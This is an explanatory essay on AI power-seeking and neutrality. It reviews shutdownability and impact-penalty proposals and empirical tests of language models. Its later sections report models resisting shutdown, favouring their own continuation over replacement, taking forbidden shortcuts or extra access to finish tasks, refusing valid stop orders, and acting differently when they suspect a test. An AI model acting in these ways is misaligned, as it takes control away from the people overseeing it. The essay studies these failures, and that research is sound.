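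One could also hold that a planner is neutral only relative to a stated sense of "neutral" and a stated baseline. Without the planner, the villagers might have taken 7,000 litres anyway, in which case its plans increased the owner's loss by 500 litres. Compared with a month in which nobody took his water without permission, the same plans led to a loss of 7,500 litres. If the well had belonged to the whole village, and the villagers had agreed to use up to 8,000 litres a month, the same plans would have taken nothing from anyone.

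Designers have to make choices like these when they want an AI system to consider other people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a goal for AI systems that combines different people's long-term power and gives weight to avoiding inequality and risk. The goal is a formula with adjustable parameters, so someone must decide how large a gain for a powerful person would make up for a loss to a weak one, and more knowledge of the world won't settle that.

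A critic might object that this third verdict lets people choose whichever baseline suits them, since the planner's owner will prefer to cite 500 litres and the well's owner 7,500. But stating the baseline lets others challenge it. Anyone who cites 500 litres has to defend the assumption that the villagers were entitled to the first 7,000.

The third verdict has the best support because it explains how the other two can both be right. The planner has no favourite goal, and the man with the well has less water. How much each fact matters depends on the decision. A villager who wants to know whether the planner will serve her garden faithfully needs to know its aims. When the village decides whether the planner may send people to the well, it must consider the effects, and it can't judge those until it has settled whose water it is.

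## Can a planner stay competent without favouring power?

A planner in the two-door world can use both doors equally often only if it sometimes returns a plan that is not the best one for its goal. Suppose the values of the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The optimal planner always gets the best of the four, which averages 0.80, while the second best averages 0.60.

The planner can choose each door equally often by taking door A whenever outcome a ranks first or second. It then gets its second-best outcome a quarter of the time, and averages ¾ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.60 = 0.75. It could also flip a coin to pick a door and then take the best outcome behind it, which averages ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625. The planner loses the least value if it takes door A unless something behind door B is worth at least 0.251 more than a.

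| Rule | Share of goals that lead to door A | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 25% | 0.80 |
| Take door A unless door B offers at least 0.251 more | 50% | 0.77 |
| Take door A if a ranks first or second | 50% | 0.75 |
| Flip a coin, then choose the best outcome behind that door | 50% | 0.625 |

All three even-handed rules give special treatment to outcome *a*, so they lack relabelling neutrality. If the ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*, the rank-based rule takes door A and gets *a*. If *a* and *b* swap places in the ranking, it should get *b*, but it still gets *a*. The coin flip fails for the same reason as the earlier rule that picked a door at random.

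The rule that loses the least value does exactly what an optimal planner would do if somebody added 0.251 to the value of a. The person supplying the goal could therefore add this bonus and leave the planner unchanged. If the designers add it secretly, the planner lacks neutrality of aim. The planner chooses each door as often in one case as in the other, but the person supplying the goal has agreed to the loss of value only in the first. This loss resembles the alignment tax, which is the performance a planner gives up by keeping to safe plans.

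### When seeking power pays

The practical worry is that a planner will gather resources or resist shutdown at other people's expense, and there are several places to intervene before it does.

One framework for predicting when an AI system would try to take over, which also covers milder kinds of power-seeking, begins with the system's abilities. It must be able to make plans, act on them consistently, and include takeover among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be gained and used. Finally, the attempt has to be worthwhile. If we put these incentives into a simple formula, a system that maximises expected value will seek power when

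p · (S − I) + (1 − p) · F > N.

Here p is the chance of success, S is the value of having succeeded, I is how much the system dislikes what it must do along the way, F is the value of a failed attempt, and N is the value of the best harmless alternative. Suppose S is 100, I is 5 and F is 0. If the harmless alternative is worth 90, the system needs a chance of success above 90/95, or about 95 per cent. If the alternative is worth 50, the system needs a chance above only 50/95, or about 53 per cent.

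Arguments that almost any goal leads to takeover usually assume that p is close to 1 and that there are many easy routes to power. The system can then ignore the risk of failure and pick a route that avoids anything its goal penalises. When power is harder to get, modest changes to the goal or to how the system chooses between plans can make the harmless plan the best one.

### Goals with limits

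A designer can put a time limit on a system's goal. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists time-bounded utility functions among the existing proposals for AI systems that accept being switched off. Such a function makes the system prefer to shut down after a certain period. The deadline also gives the system less reason to gather resources, because resources take time to become useful.

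Suppose a planner can make one chair a day by hand, or spend five days taking over a workshop and then make three a day. After T days it will have T chairs by the first plan and 3(T − 5) by the second, so taking over the workshop yields more chairs only if T is more than 7.5. The planner therefore works by hand if it has a week, making seven chairs instead of six, and takes over the workshop if it has 30 days, making 75 instead of 30.

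The short deadline rules out long projects, which are often the ones people most want help with. It also doesn't prevent harm that takes less than a week. If nothing after the deadline counts, the planner has no reason to avoid breaking the tools on the last day.

Limits on scope are harder to get right. As Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips showed, a planner with a modest target may still gather resources to become slightly more certain of reaching it. We could give the top score to every plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, though an ordinary utility function can't do this because it scores outcomes, not chances. The planner would then have no reason to keep checking, but all plans above the threshold would tie, so the goal would no longer determine whether it takes the neighbour's bicycle or asks for it.

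Deciding that a week's worth of chairs is enough is a value judgement, and the person who wants the chairs can make it. The planner stays neutral because it adds no aims of its own, but this also means it can't set a limit when somebody asks for as much profit as possible over ten years. If a developer imposed a one-week limit on every request, that would put the value judgement back into the planner, and a user who wanted to restore a forest would get a poor plan.

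### Penalising changes in ability

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tried to make an agent cautious without telling it what to be careful of. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent its main reward but deducts a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. Losing a tool or damaging a room interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

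For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, x) be the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action x in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty and the new reward are

PENALTY(s, x) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, x) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R′(s, x) = R(s, x) − λ · PENALTY(s, x) / SCALE(s).

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that doing nothing would leave the agent able to get 4, 6 and 10 points on three auxiliary goals. Collecting some tools would change these scores to 7, 8 and 10, a total change of 5. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the tests, the penalty is 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17 points. The penalty would be the same if the agent instead broke something and reduced the original scores to 1, 4 and 10.

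Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with something the agent should avoid, such as pushing a crate permanently into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. An ordinary learning agent did all three. The full version of the method, which compares acting with waiting over several steps, got the best available result in all five worlds. When the method penalised only decreases, the agent disabled the switch, as expected. Random auxiliary goals worked well even though none was designed to describe the side effects, and in one test five were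 enough.

A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch, because it could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch afterwards. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a point for each step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step and disabling it on the next is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 point, although being shut down would lose the agent about 250.

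In the off-switch world, the best result was that the agent left the switch alone but never reached the rewarded square, which was its whole task. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal in worlds where reaching it ended the game, because ending the game would have removed its ability to pursue anything else.

The method would not make the planner use the two doors equally often. Suppose the planner can wait at the start or in either room without gaining anything, the auxiliary goals give one point for reaching each outcome, and the scale stays fixed at 4. Door A removes three options at once, while door B removes one and choosing an outcome behind it removes two more. Both routes therefore carry a penalty of λ × 3/4, or half a point if λ is 2/3. The planner waits forever when no outcome is worth more than 0.5, which happens for one goal in 16. Otherwise it still uses door B three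 times out of four. Its average falls from 0.80 to 0.775.

### Who decides what doing nothing means?

The penalty depends on a comparison with inaction, which can be defined in several ways. An agent that compares the present with a world where it never acted has an incentive to undo its own work. If it is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing, at every step, acting now with doing nothing now.

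That choice causes a different problem, which Daniel Filan raised when he interviewed Turner on the podcast AXRP. Suppose an agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing means letting the vase break, so the agent is penalised for closing it. Turner replied that the comparison was meant to let people respond to the agent's actions, but that it can't distinguish people from the wind. He didn't yet know a cleaner way to do this.

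Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the main reward might be. This is partly a judgement of fact, but the choice of auxiliary goals and of what counts as inaction also reflects what people want to protect. The judgement can be part of the goal, because R′ is a reward function that an ordinary optimal planner can maximise. In principle, the person who supplies the task could also supply the penalty.

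This gives other people limited help because the formula measures the planner's own abilities. The planner incurs no penalty for draining a neighbour's well if doing so doesn't affect its ability to achieve any of the auxiliary goals. Filan asked why the method did not measure people's abilities instead, and Turner said it was hard to specify everything a person could do. The people supplying goals may also set the penalty too low. Turner expected competing firms to allow their systems a little more impact each time, which was one reason he had become less hopeful about using the method on very capable AI.

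### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

Penalties require somebody to say what the planner should avoid changing. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor instead proposed limiting how hard a system searches for the best plan. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution over plans, such as the things people ordinarily do when faced with a task. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities.

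If P(π) is the base probability of plan π, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most P(π)/q. This gives a guarantee about harm:

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

The guarantee covers any harm measurable with non-negative numbers, even one nobody anticipated. Suppose one person in 1,000 who needed to post a letter would take the neighbour's bicycle without asking. A quantiliser that picks from the best tenth of plans has at most a 1 in 100 chance of taking it, while the optimal planner with twenty minutes left will take it every time.

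The trade-off between competence and safety is worst for difficult tasks. If only one ordinary plan in a million would work, a quantiliser that picks from the best tenth succeeds at most once in 100,000 attempts. Picking only from the best millionth would let it succeed every time, but would also allow a million times as much harm as ordinary behaviour. The guarantee is also only as good as the ordinary behaviour it is based on. If a person has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each time they do a task, a system modelled on them that repeats the task thousands of times will probably cause one.

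In the two-door world, how often the quantiliser takes each door depends on the base distribution. With four equally likely outcomes and q at one half, the quantiliser is the same as the earlier rule that picks from the top two, so it still takes door B 75 per cent of the time, with an average value of 0.70. If the base distribution instead picks a door at random and then an outcome behind it, the quantiliser takes each door half the time on average, but its average value falls to about 0.67. This balance comes from someone's decision to make doors, rather than outcomes, equally likely, and not from limiting the search.

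Someone has to decide whose behaviour the planner should copy, and that decision is a value judgement whenever it affects people. For example, the way farmers ordinarily behave when they have plenty of water may be harmful in a village with one well.

The designers can let users supply the base distribution and q, but they can't reproduce a quantiliser by giving an optimal planner a different ordinary goal. Expected utility is an average over what might happen, so a mixture of plans can never score higher than its best plan, and an optimal planner has a reason to pick that plan every time. A goal that made the whole best tenth equally valuable would let the planner choose among those plans at random, but would give it no reason to match how often people choose each one. The restriction is therefore part of how the planner chooses, even when someone else sets it.

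### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, addresses survival by suggesting that we train AI systems to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the system, and its length is the time until shutdown. The system might prefer making 100 paperclips to making 90 if both trajectories last a day, but have no preference between making 100 in a day-long trajectory and a million in a year-long one.

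Thornley defines preference by behaviour. A system prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This makes its preferences incomplete, which is different from valuing the two options equally. In his ice cream example, somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single set of numbers can represent all three choices.

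Philosophers have shown that some agents with incomplete preferences can end up paying for an option they could have had for free. Thornley replies that a system can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. He cares less about whether a philosopher would call that rational than about whether engineers can build a system that does it.

The real world involves chance, so most plans could end in an early or a late shutdown. Thornley shows that, together with some further conditions, his requirement leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. If two plans can lead to the same finite set of lengths, the system chooses the one with the higher value of

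Σ u(π | l),

where u(π | l) is the expected utility of plan π given that the trajectory has length l, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. The chance of each length has dropped out.

Suppose a system that makes paperclips can leave its off-switch alone or spend one paperclip's worth of material to disable it.

| Plan | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late |
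|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| Disable the switch | 1% | 9 | 99 |

An ordinary optimal planner compares 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 with 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.1 and disables the switch. Under Neutrality+, the system compares 10 + 100 = 110 with 9 + 99 = 108 and leaves the switch alone. It behaves as though it could not affect its chances of being shut down, so it treats any resources used to change them as wasted.

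This rule removes the incentive to make sacrifices in order to run for longer, but it leaves much of the rest of the tendency towards power, including the incentive to gather resources. All four outcomes in the two-door world take the same number of steps, so the system still takes door B for 18 of the 24 rankings. If seizing a power station would produce more paperclips however long the system runs, it will seize the station, even if this also makes it harder to switch off.

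### Neutral about length, and less useful?

To train such a system, Thornley and his colleagues put it through a series of nearly identical episodes. They reduce the reward each time it repeats a length and prevent it from remembering what it chose before. The paper *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reports the first tests, in which simple agents collected coins in a grid world. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to deep reinforcement learning. They multiply the reward by

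0.9^(n − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the number of the current episode, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how often the agent has already chosen its current length. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in all three previous episodes, a fourth long run earns only about 85 per cent of the usual reward, while a short run earns about 117 per cent.

Their agents could press a button to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by how evenly the agents divided their choices between the lengths:

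neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l).

With two lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the number of coins the agent collected divided by the most it could have collected at the length it chose. On new grid worlds, the agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. They were also 11 or 18 per cent more useful than agents trained in the ordinary way, depending on the learning algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest this is because choosing at random helped keep the agents from memorising the training worlds. They also tested the method on a language model.

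In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out an important part of competence. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 100 coins, while one that chooses each equally often averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score because each collects every coin available in the time it has. The loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more rewarding. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, but overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

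Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would better match what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent that maximises expected coins has to prefer the longer run, and agents with that preference may resist shutdown. The coin example also assumes that the agent can choose the length of its run with certainty. When the length is uncertain, a system that follows Neutrality+ doesn't need to choose at random. Even so, in the paperclip example, the system leaves the switch alone and gives up 43.1 expected paperclips to save one paperclip's worth of material.

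That trade-off may be worthwhile only if the goal is dangerous. Thorstad doubts that it is necessary, because he thinks arguments that advanced AI would resist shutdown on the way to catastrophe rest on assumptions that still need support. He suggests instead a preference that depends on what people ask for. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A goal could similarly reward paperclips but give considerable weight to stopping on request. If the goal deducted 50 points for disabling the switch after such a request, an ordinary optimal planner in the example above would expect 48.1 points from disabling the switch, and so would leave it alone.

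Thornley thinks an aversion like this is hard to instil reliably, because it depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an assistant that avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. A planner that takes its goal from outside doesn't have to learn the aversion, but somebody still has to describe it correctly.

The main advantage of indifference to length is that it avoids most of that description. It still involves a judgement that people's control over the switch matters more than the paperclips the planner loses by leaving it to them. We can't express this judgement as an ordinary utility function, because the rule ignores how likely each length is, but we could put it in the planner's model of the world instead. An optimal planner whose model treats the chance of each length as fixed and equal would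 rank these plans just as Neutrality+ does. Its aims would be neutral, and it would protect the switch because somebody had given it a model that was usefully wrong about those chances.

### Goals inside larger plans

None of these restrictions gives the planner a reason of its own to leave anything for others. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that instrumental goals can provide such a reason, because something sought as part of a larger plan should not get in the way of the plan's other parts.

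Suppose someone baking a cake has 20 pounds and sends a helper to buy flour. Paying 5 pounds gives a 95 per cent chance of getting the flour, while paying 20 makes it certain. If flour were the helper's final goal, it would spend all 20 pounds. But the cake also needs eggs, which cost 10 pounds, so spending everything on flour guarantees there will be no cake. A helper that treats flour as a subgoal spends 5 pounds and leaves enough for the eggs.

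Even without knowing the recipe, a helper that knows the flour is part of some larger plan has reason to save money, keep the kitchen usable and avoid changes that are hard to undo. The other parts of the plan will probably also need the means that are useful for most goals, so the usefulness of those means now gives the helper a reason for restraint. Wentworth and Lorell suggest extending this idea to an AI system's highest goals, so that it would treat even those as instrumental and have no final goal.

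This is a promising way to write goals for a planner. Most requests are part of a larger plan, and someone who asks for flour is seldom willing to pay any price for it. An optimal planner could follow the idea without special machinery if its goal included the likely needs of the rest of the plan. The drawback is that the planner will hold back resources that turn out not to be needed, and may fail to get the flour when a little more money would have bought it.

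The idea also depends on whose plans count. A planner making paperclips can treat every step as instrumental and coordinate its mines and factories perfectly, yet leave nothing for anyone else. To make it treat people's projects as other parts of the same plan, someone has to decide which people to include and what to do when their projects conflict. The helper has reason to leave money for the eggs, but no reason to leave flour in the shop for the next customer unless somebody has decided that the customer's cake matters too.

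## Could neutrality be tested in a trained system?

If the helper comes back from the shop with three bags of flour, we can't tell from the bags alone whether anything is wrong. The recipe may need three bags, or it may need only one and the helper likes having flour to spare. The helper may also have learned the job from a baker who always bought three, or seen that somebody else had written "stock up" on the shopping list.

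A test of a trained planner has to separate the same explanations for why its plans seek power. Seeking the power that the goal requires is no evidence against neutrality of aim, since any good planner would do so. Seeking more than that is evidence, because the goal doesn't account for it. Habits learned from examples are also evidence against neutrality, as is behaviour that comes from instructions outside the goal, such as a line added by the developer. A system with such habits or instructions may have no aims of its own, but its plans still favour something that the user didn't ask for.

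### Two hundred and forty trials

The two-door example suggests a way to run the test. We would put the system in an environment where we know the best plan for every goal, give it every relabelling of a goal, and check whether its mistakes favour particular options. Ten trials for each of the 24 rankings would make 240 trials, and a perfect planner would take door B in exactly 180 of them. If a planner makes mistakes but has relabelling neutrality, its count will vary around 180, because door B's average share is 75 per cent however good the planner is.

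Suppose the system takes door B 216 times. If the trials are independent, the standard deviation of this count for a planner with relabelling neutrality is at most √(240 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 6.7, so 216 is more than five standard deviations above the expected count. Such a planner would reach 216 less than once in a million tests. The system's behaviour therefore shows a preference for door B that the goals don't explain.

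The mistakes show where the extra 36 choices came from. Compare a planner that reaches the best outcome 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time, with one way of scoring 216:

| Goals | Trials | Expected mistakes with relabelling neutrality | Mistakes of the system that scores 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome a ranked first | 60 | 18 through door B | 45 through door B |
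| Outcome b, c or d ranked first | 180 | 18 through door A | 9 through door A |
| Total for door B | 240 | 180 | 216 |

The neutral planner's mistakes cancel out, although it goes through the wrong door in 30 per cent of the trials in the first row and only 10 per cent of those in the second. A tester who compared these rates instead of the counts would wrongly conclude that the planner favours door B.

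A count of 216 could mean that the system favors having more options, favors door B itself, or sometimes overlooks door A. To find out which, we can repeat the test with three outcomes behind door A and one behind door B. If the system now takes door A 216 times, it favors the room with more options. If it takes door B more than the expected 60 times, the cause is something about door B itself.

A faulty system can also get a count of 180. One that picks outcomes at random gets 180 on average, and so does one that favours b over c, because b and c are behind the same door. The tester should also check that the system reaches each outcome about 60 times, and record how often it reaches the outcome ranked first.

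Testers can measure the strength of a preference by using goals that assign points to outcomes. If outcome a is worth 10 points and testers gradually raise the value of b from 8, the planner that adds a hidden point to everything behind door B will switch doors when b passes 9.

In larger worlds, a tester doesn't have to try every ranking of the outcomes. Ten outcomes can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but the tester can take one goal and shift its values around the outcomes one place at a time. This produces ten goals in which each outcome gets each value once, and a planner with relabelling neutrality should reach every outcome equally often across them.

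### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. A standard algorithm finds the shortest paths, so they could mark every move as right or wrong. They then reflected the maze, rotated it, flipped it across its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

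That is encouraging, but they compared overall performance, not individual choices. A system that always turned left when two paths were equally short could score the same before and after a reflection.

Their experiments with keys are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

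This separates a resource that the goal requires from one that it doesn't. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. They didn't test this, but replacing the key with a pebble might. If the model ignored a useless pebble, that association would explain its behavior better than a general tendency to seek out objects.

### Why real tasks are harder to test

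Most real tasks have no known best plan. Nobody can say exactly how much access a system needs to repair a faulty server, so the tester has to judge whether it took too much.

Goals expressed in words are also hard to swap. We can exchange the values of b and c without changing anything else, but "delete the report and keep the drafts" is a much odder request than "keep the report and delete the drafts", and a system may suspect a mistake and ask. A system that refuses to harm people will help with a harmless goal but reject a relabelled version that requires harm, so it fails the test because of a preference that most people want it to have.

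Finally, a system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This may matter little in a maze but matters a good deal when the test involves switching the system off.

### When the machine is about to shut down

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported the best-known experiment on shutdown. A language model worked through arithmetic problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, preventing the model from finishing. The researchers recorded how often the model interfered with the shutdown.

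Palisade found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, interfered with shutdown in 23.4 per cent of runs, despite instructions to allow it. BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, published a small replication by a project participant. It found interference in about 15 per cent of 100 runs (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 22 per cent).

Researchers at Google DeepMind had replied to Palisade that the instructions were ambiguous, because they asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When the BlueDot participant adapted the researchers' clearer wording, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, o4-mini did not interfere in any of 100 runs. The true rate of interference could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

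The reply used a stricter measure, which counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs when instructed to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. It still complied every time when the message added that a newer model would replace it.

The most useful comparison for testing neutrality moved the shutdown to the end, after the model had submitted its answers. Staying on then served no purpose, and the model complied in every run. This suggests that it had resisted shutdown in order to finish the arithmetic rather than because it valued survival. But some readers of the reply pointed out that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts resistance for that reason.

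It is less clear whether the model's resistance to shutdown counts against neutrality of aim. If allowing shutdown was part of the goal, the model put another part first without good reason. If the goal was only to finish the problems, staying on was a means to that goal. The experiment can distinguish survival that helps with the task from survival for its own sake, but it can't establish which instruction should have taken priority.

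Gemini too may have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 89 per cent of the runs where it was warned in advance but didn't comply at once, it questioned in its written reasoning whether the message was part of the challenge. A person in an escape room might wonder the same about a surprise announcement.

### How much the wording can change

InstrumentalEval, published by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, contains 76 scenarios designed to draw out behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. Hoscilowicz (2026) used it in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* to test how far a short addition to the prompt can change a model's answers. One addition was an instruction to put uninterrupted completion of the model's objective first, and the other was an instruction to be transparent and accept being overruled. Another language model judged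 whether each answer proposed or endorsed the behaviour in question.

For the instruction-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, the rate was 81.7 per cent with the first addition and 2.8 per cent with the second. The gap was smaller, about 35 points, for the version without that training. Part of the fall came from refusals to do the task, which rose from 12.7 to 19.7 per cent in the instruction-trained model.

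This is strong evidence that instructions can produce or suppress the behaviour. It is little evidence of what the model would do without them, because Hoscilowicz reports no results for the unmodified prompts. It also can't distinguish power that the goal requires from power beyond what it requires, since the judge labels the behaviour without comparing it with a best plan. If the user writes the added instruction, it is arguably part of the goal, so a neutral planner should follow it.

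### Swapping roles

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes the model's role instead of its goal. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model must say whether to replace an AI system with a candidate that scores slightly better on average. It answers twice, with the same scores, once in the role of the existing system and once as the candidate. A model that decides only by the scores should give the same answer both times.

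Thirteen of the 23 models changed their preference with their role in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, favouring keeping the existing system when they played it but replacing it when they played the candidate. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

A model that flipped a coin for every answer would contradict itself in this way 25 per cent of the time, so a moderate rate could be noise. But such a model would contradict itself in the opposite way just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues say that the opposite contradiction was extremely rare. As with the doors, the evidence of bias is that the errors are mostly in one direction.

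The swap separates a preference for one's own side from a judgement about the scores, but it doesn't separate a preference for survival from playing a part. The prompt assigns the role, and the model might argue for whichever side it is given, as a member of a debating club might. The wording again made a large difference. The instruction-trained Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 76.6 per cent to 48.3 when the prompt told the model to put the company's interests above its own, and to 32.1 when the prompt told it to accept replacement.

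The researchers also told two versions of Qwen3-30B that they were being evaluated. The rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent in the version trained to reason at length and hardly changed in the other. This could mean that the reasoning version behaves better when told it is being tested, but the drop could also be chance, because that version's normal rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between repeated runs.

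A low rate isn't proof of good judgement either, because a model that always agrees to be replaced is as consistent as one that weighs the evidence. In a further test under its own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to its replacement in 51 to 100 per cent of trials for nearly every challenger, including some with lower reported scores.

### Taking away the usefulness

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the explanations in realistic work. It tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval. Each task had eight versions, which varied such things as whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether it helped. A program checked the final state of the computer, so the main results didn't depend on a judge's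 reading of the model's motives.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). The counts below for vague rules and permitted shortcuts are calculated from the percentage differences the researchers report.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Rules are vague, official procedure works | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
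| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless cut the number of runs that used it from 17 to one. The models evidently took it because it helped, not out of a general habit of taking whatever was available. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed by reading the logs, the model had tried the official procedure first. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

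Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In one such case, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, covered a budget shortfall with another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Closing the gap required the transfer, but the rules forbade it. If the goal included those rules, an optimal planner would have stopped. In that case, GLM-5.1 put finishing the task above its other instructions, which counts against its neutrality of aim.

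Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in 11 runs that a model suspected it was being tested, but a model could suspect this without writing it down. Their comparisons can separate usefulness from habit and permission from prohibition, but they don't show where a model learned to break a rule when the official procedure fails.

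### Measuring the excess

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure directly whether models take more power than a task needs. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer, and another language model checked whether they did more than the task required, such as gathering unnecessary data or giving themselves extra access. The checker flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. After a statistical correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent. Threatening to terminate a model if it failed too many tasks did not increase the average rate.

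To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers instructed one model to gain privileges and keep going after signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs. The design can therefore distinguish open, instructed power-seeking from ordinary work without it, though the judge may miss subtler cases.

The weak point of this test is that no algorithm supplies the minimum each task needed, so the judge has to decide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the minimum most often because it tended to start the next job in the queue without being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute this largely to the model hallucinating instructions. A model can therefore exceed the minimum by mistake, without seeking power.

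The low rates also leave out refusals to stop, which the researchers counted separately as resistance to changing a goal. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of messages that told it to abandon its task, even though they contained the correct security code. It reasoned that somebody might have stolen the code. Including these refusals would make the model look much less willing to give up control, but a cautious administrator might also question an unexpected order. As in the arithmetic experiment, the verdict depends on which instructions belong to the goal.

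None of these designs deals well with behaviour learned from examples. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human writing, in which people protect those they care about, or may have a more general aversion to harming other agents. Watching the models can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare two similar models, one of them trained without examples of people protecting others.

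### Is there a planner inside?

A behavioural test treats the whole system as the planner. We could learn more if a trained network contained a separate part that took in a goal and returned a plan, because we could then examine that part or change its goal without rewriting the prompt.

Researchers have found signs of planning in networks built for games. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a chess network that represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns, and a network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that encodes a sequence of moves that solves it. Such plans can be limited in length. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that on an enlarged Sokoban level, a network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed to solve the puzzle. Each of these networks also learned one game with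 one objective, so finding its plans doesn't show that it could take a different goal.

Language models can be given many goals, but researchers have mostly looked for planning in narrow tasks such as rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied how models from three families, given the first line of a couplet, arrived at the rhyme in the second. It used probing, in which a small program tries to read information from the network's internal activity. It also used patching, in which researchers replace some of that activity with activity from another run and see whether the output changes.

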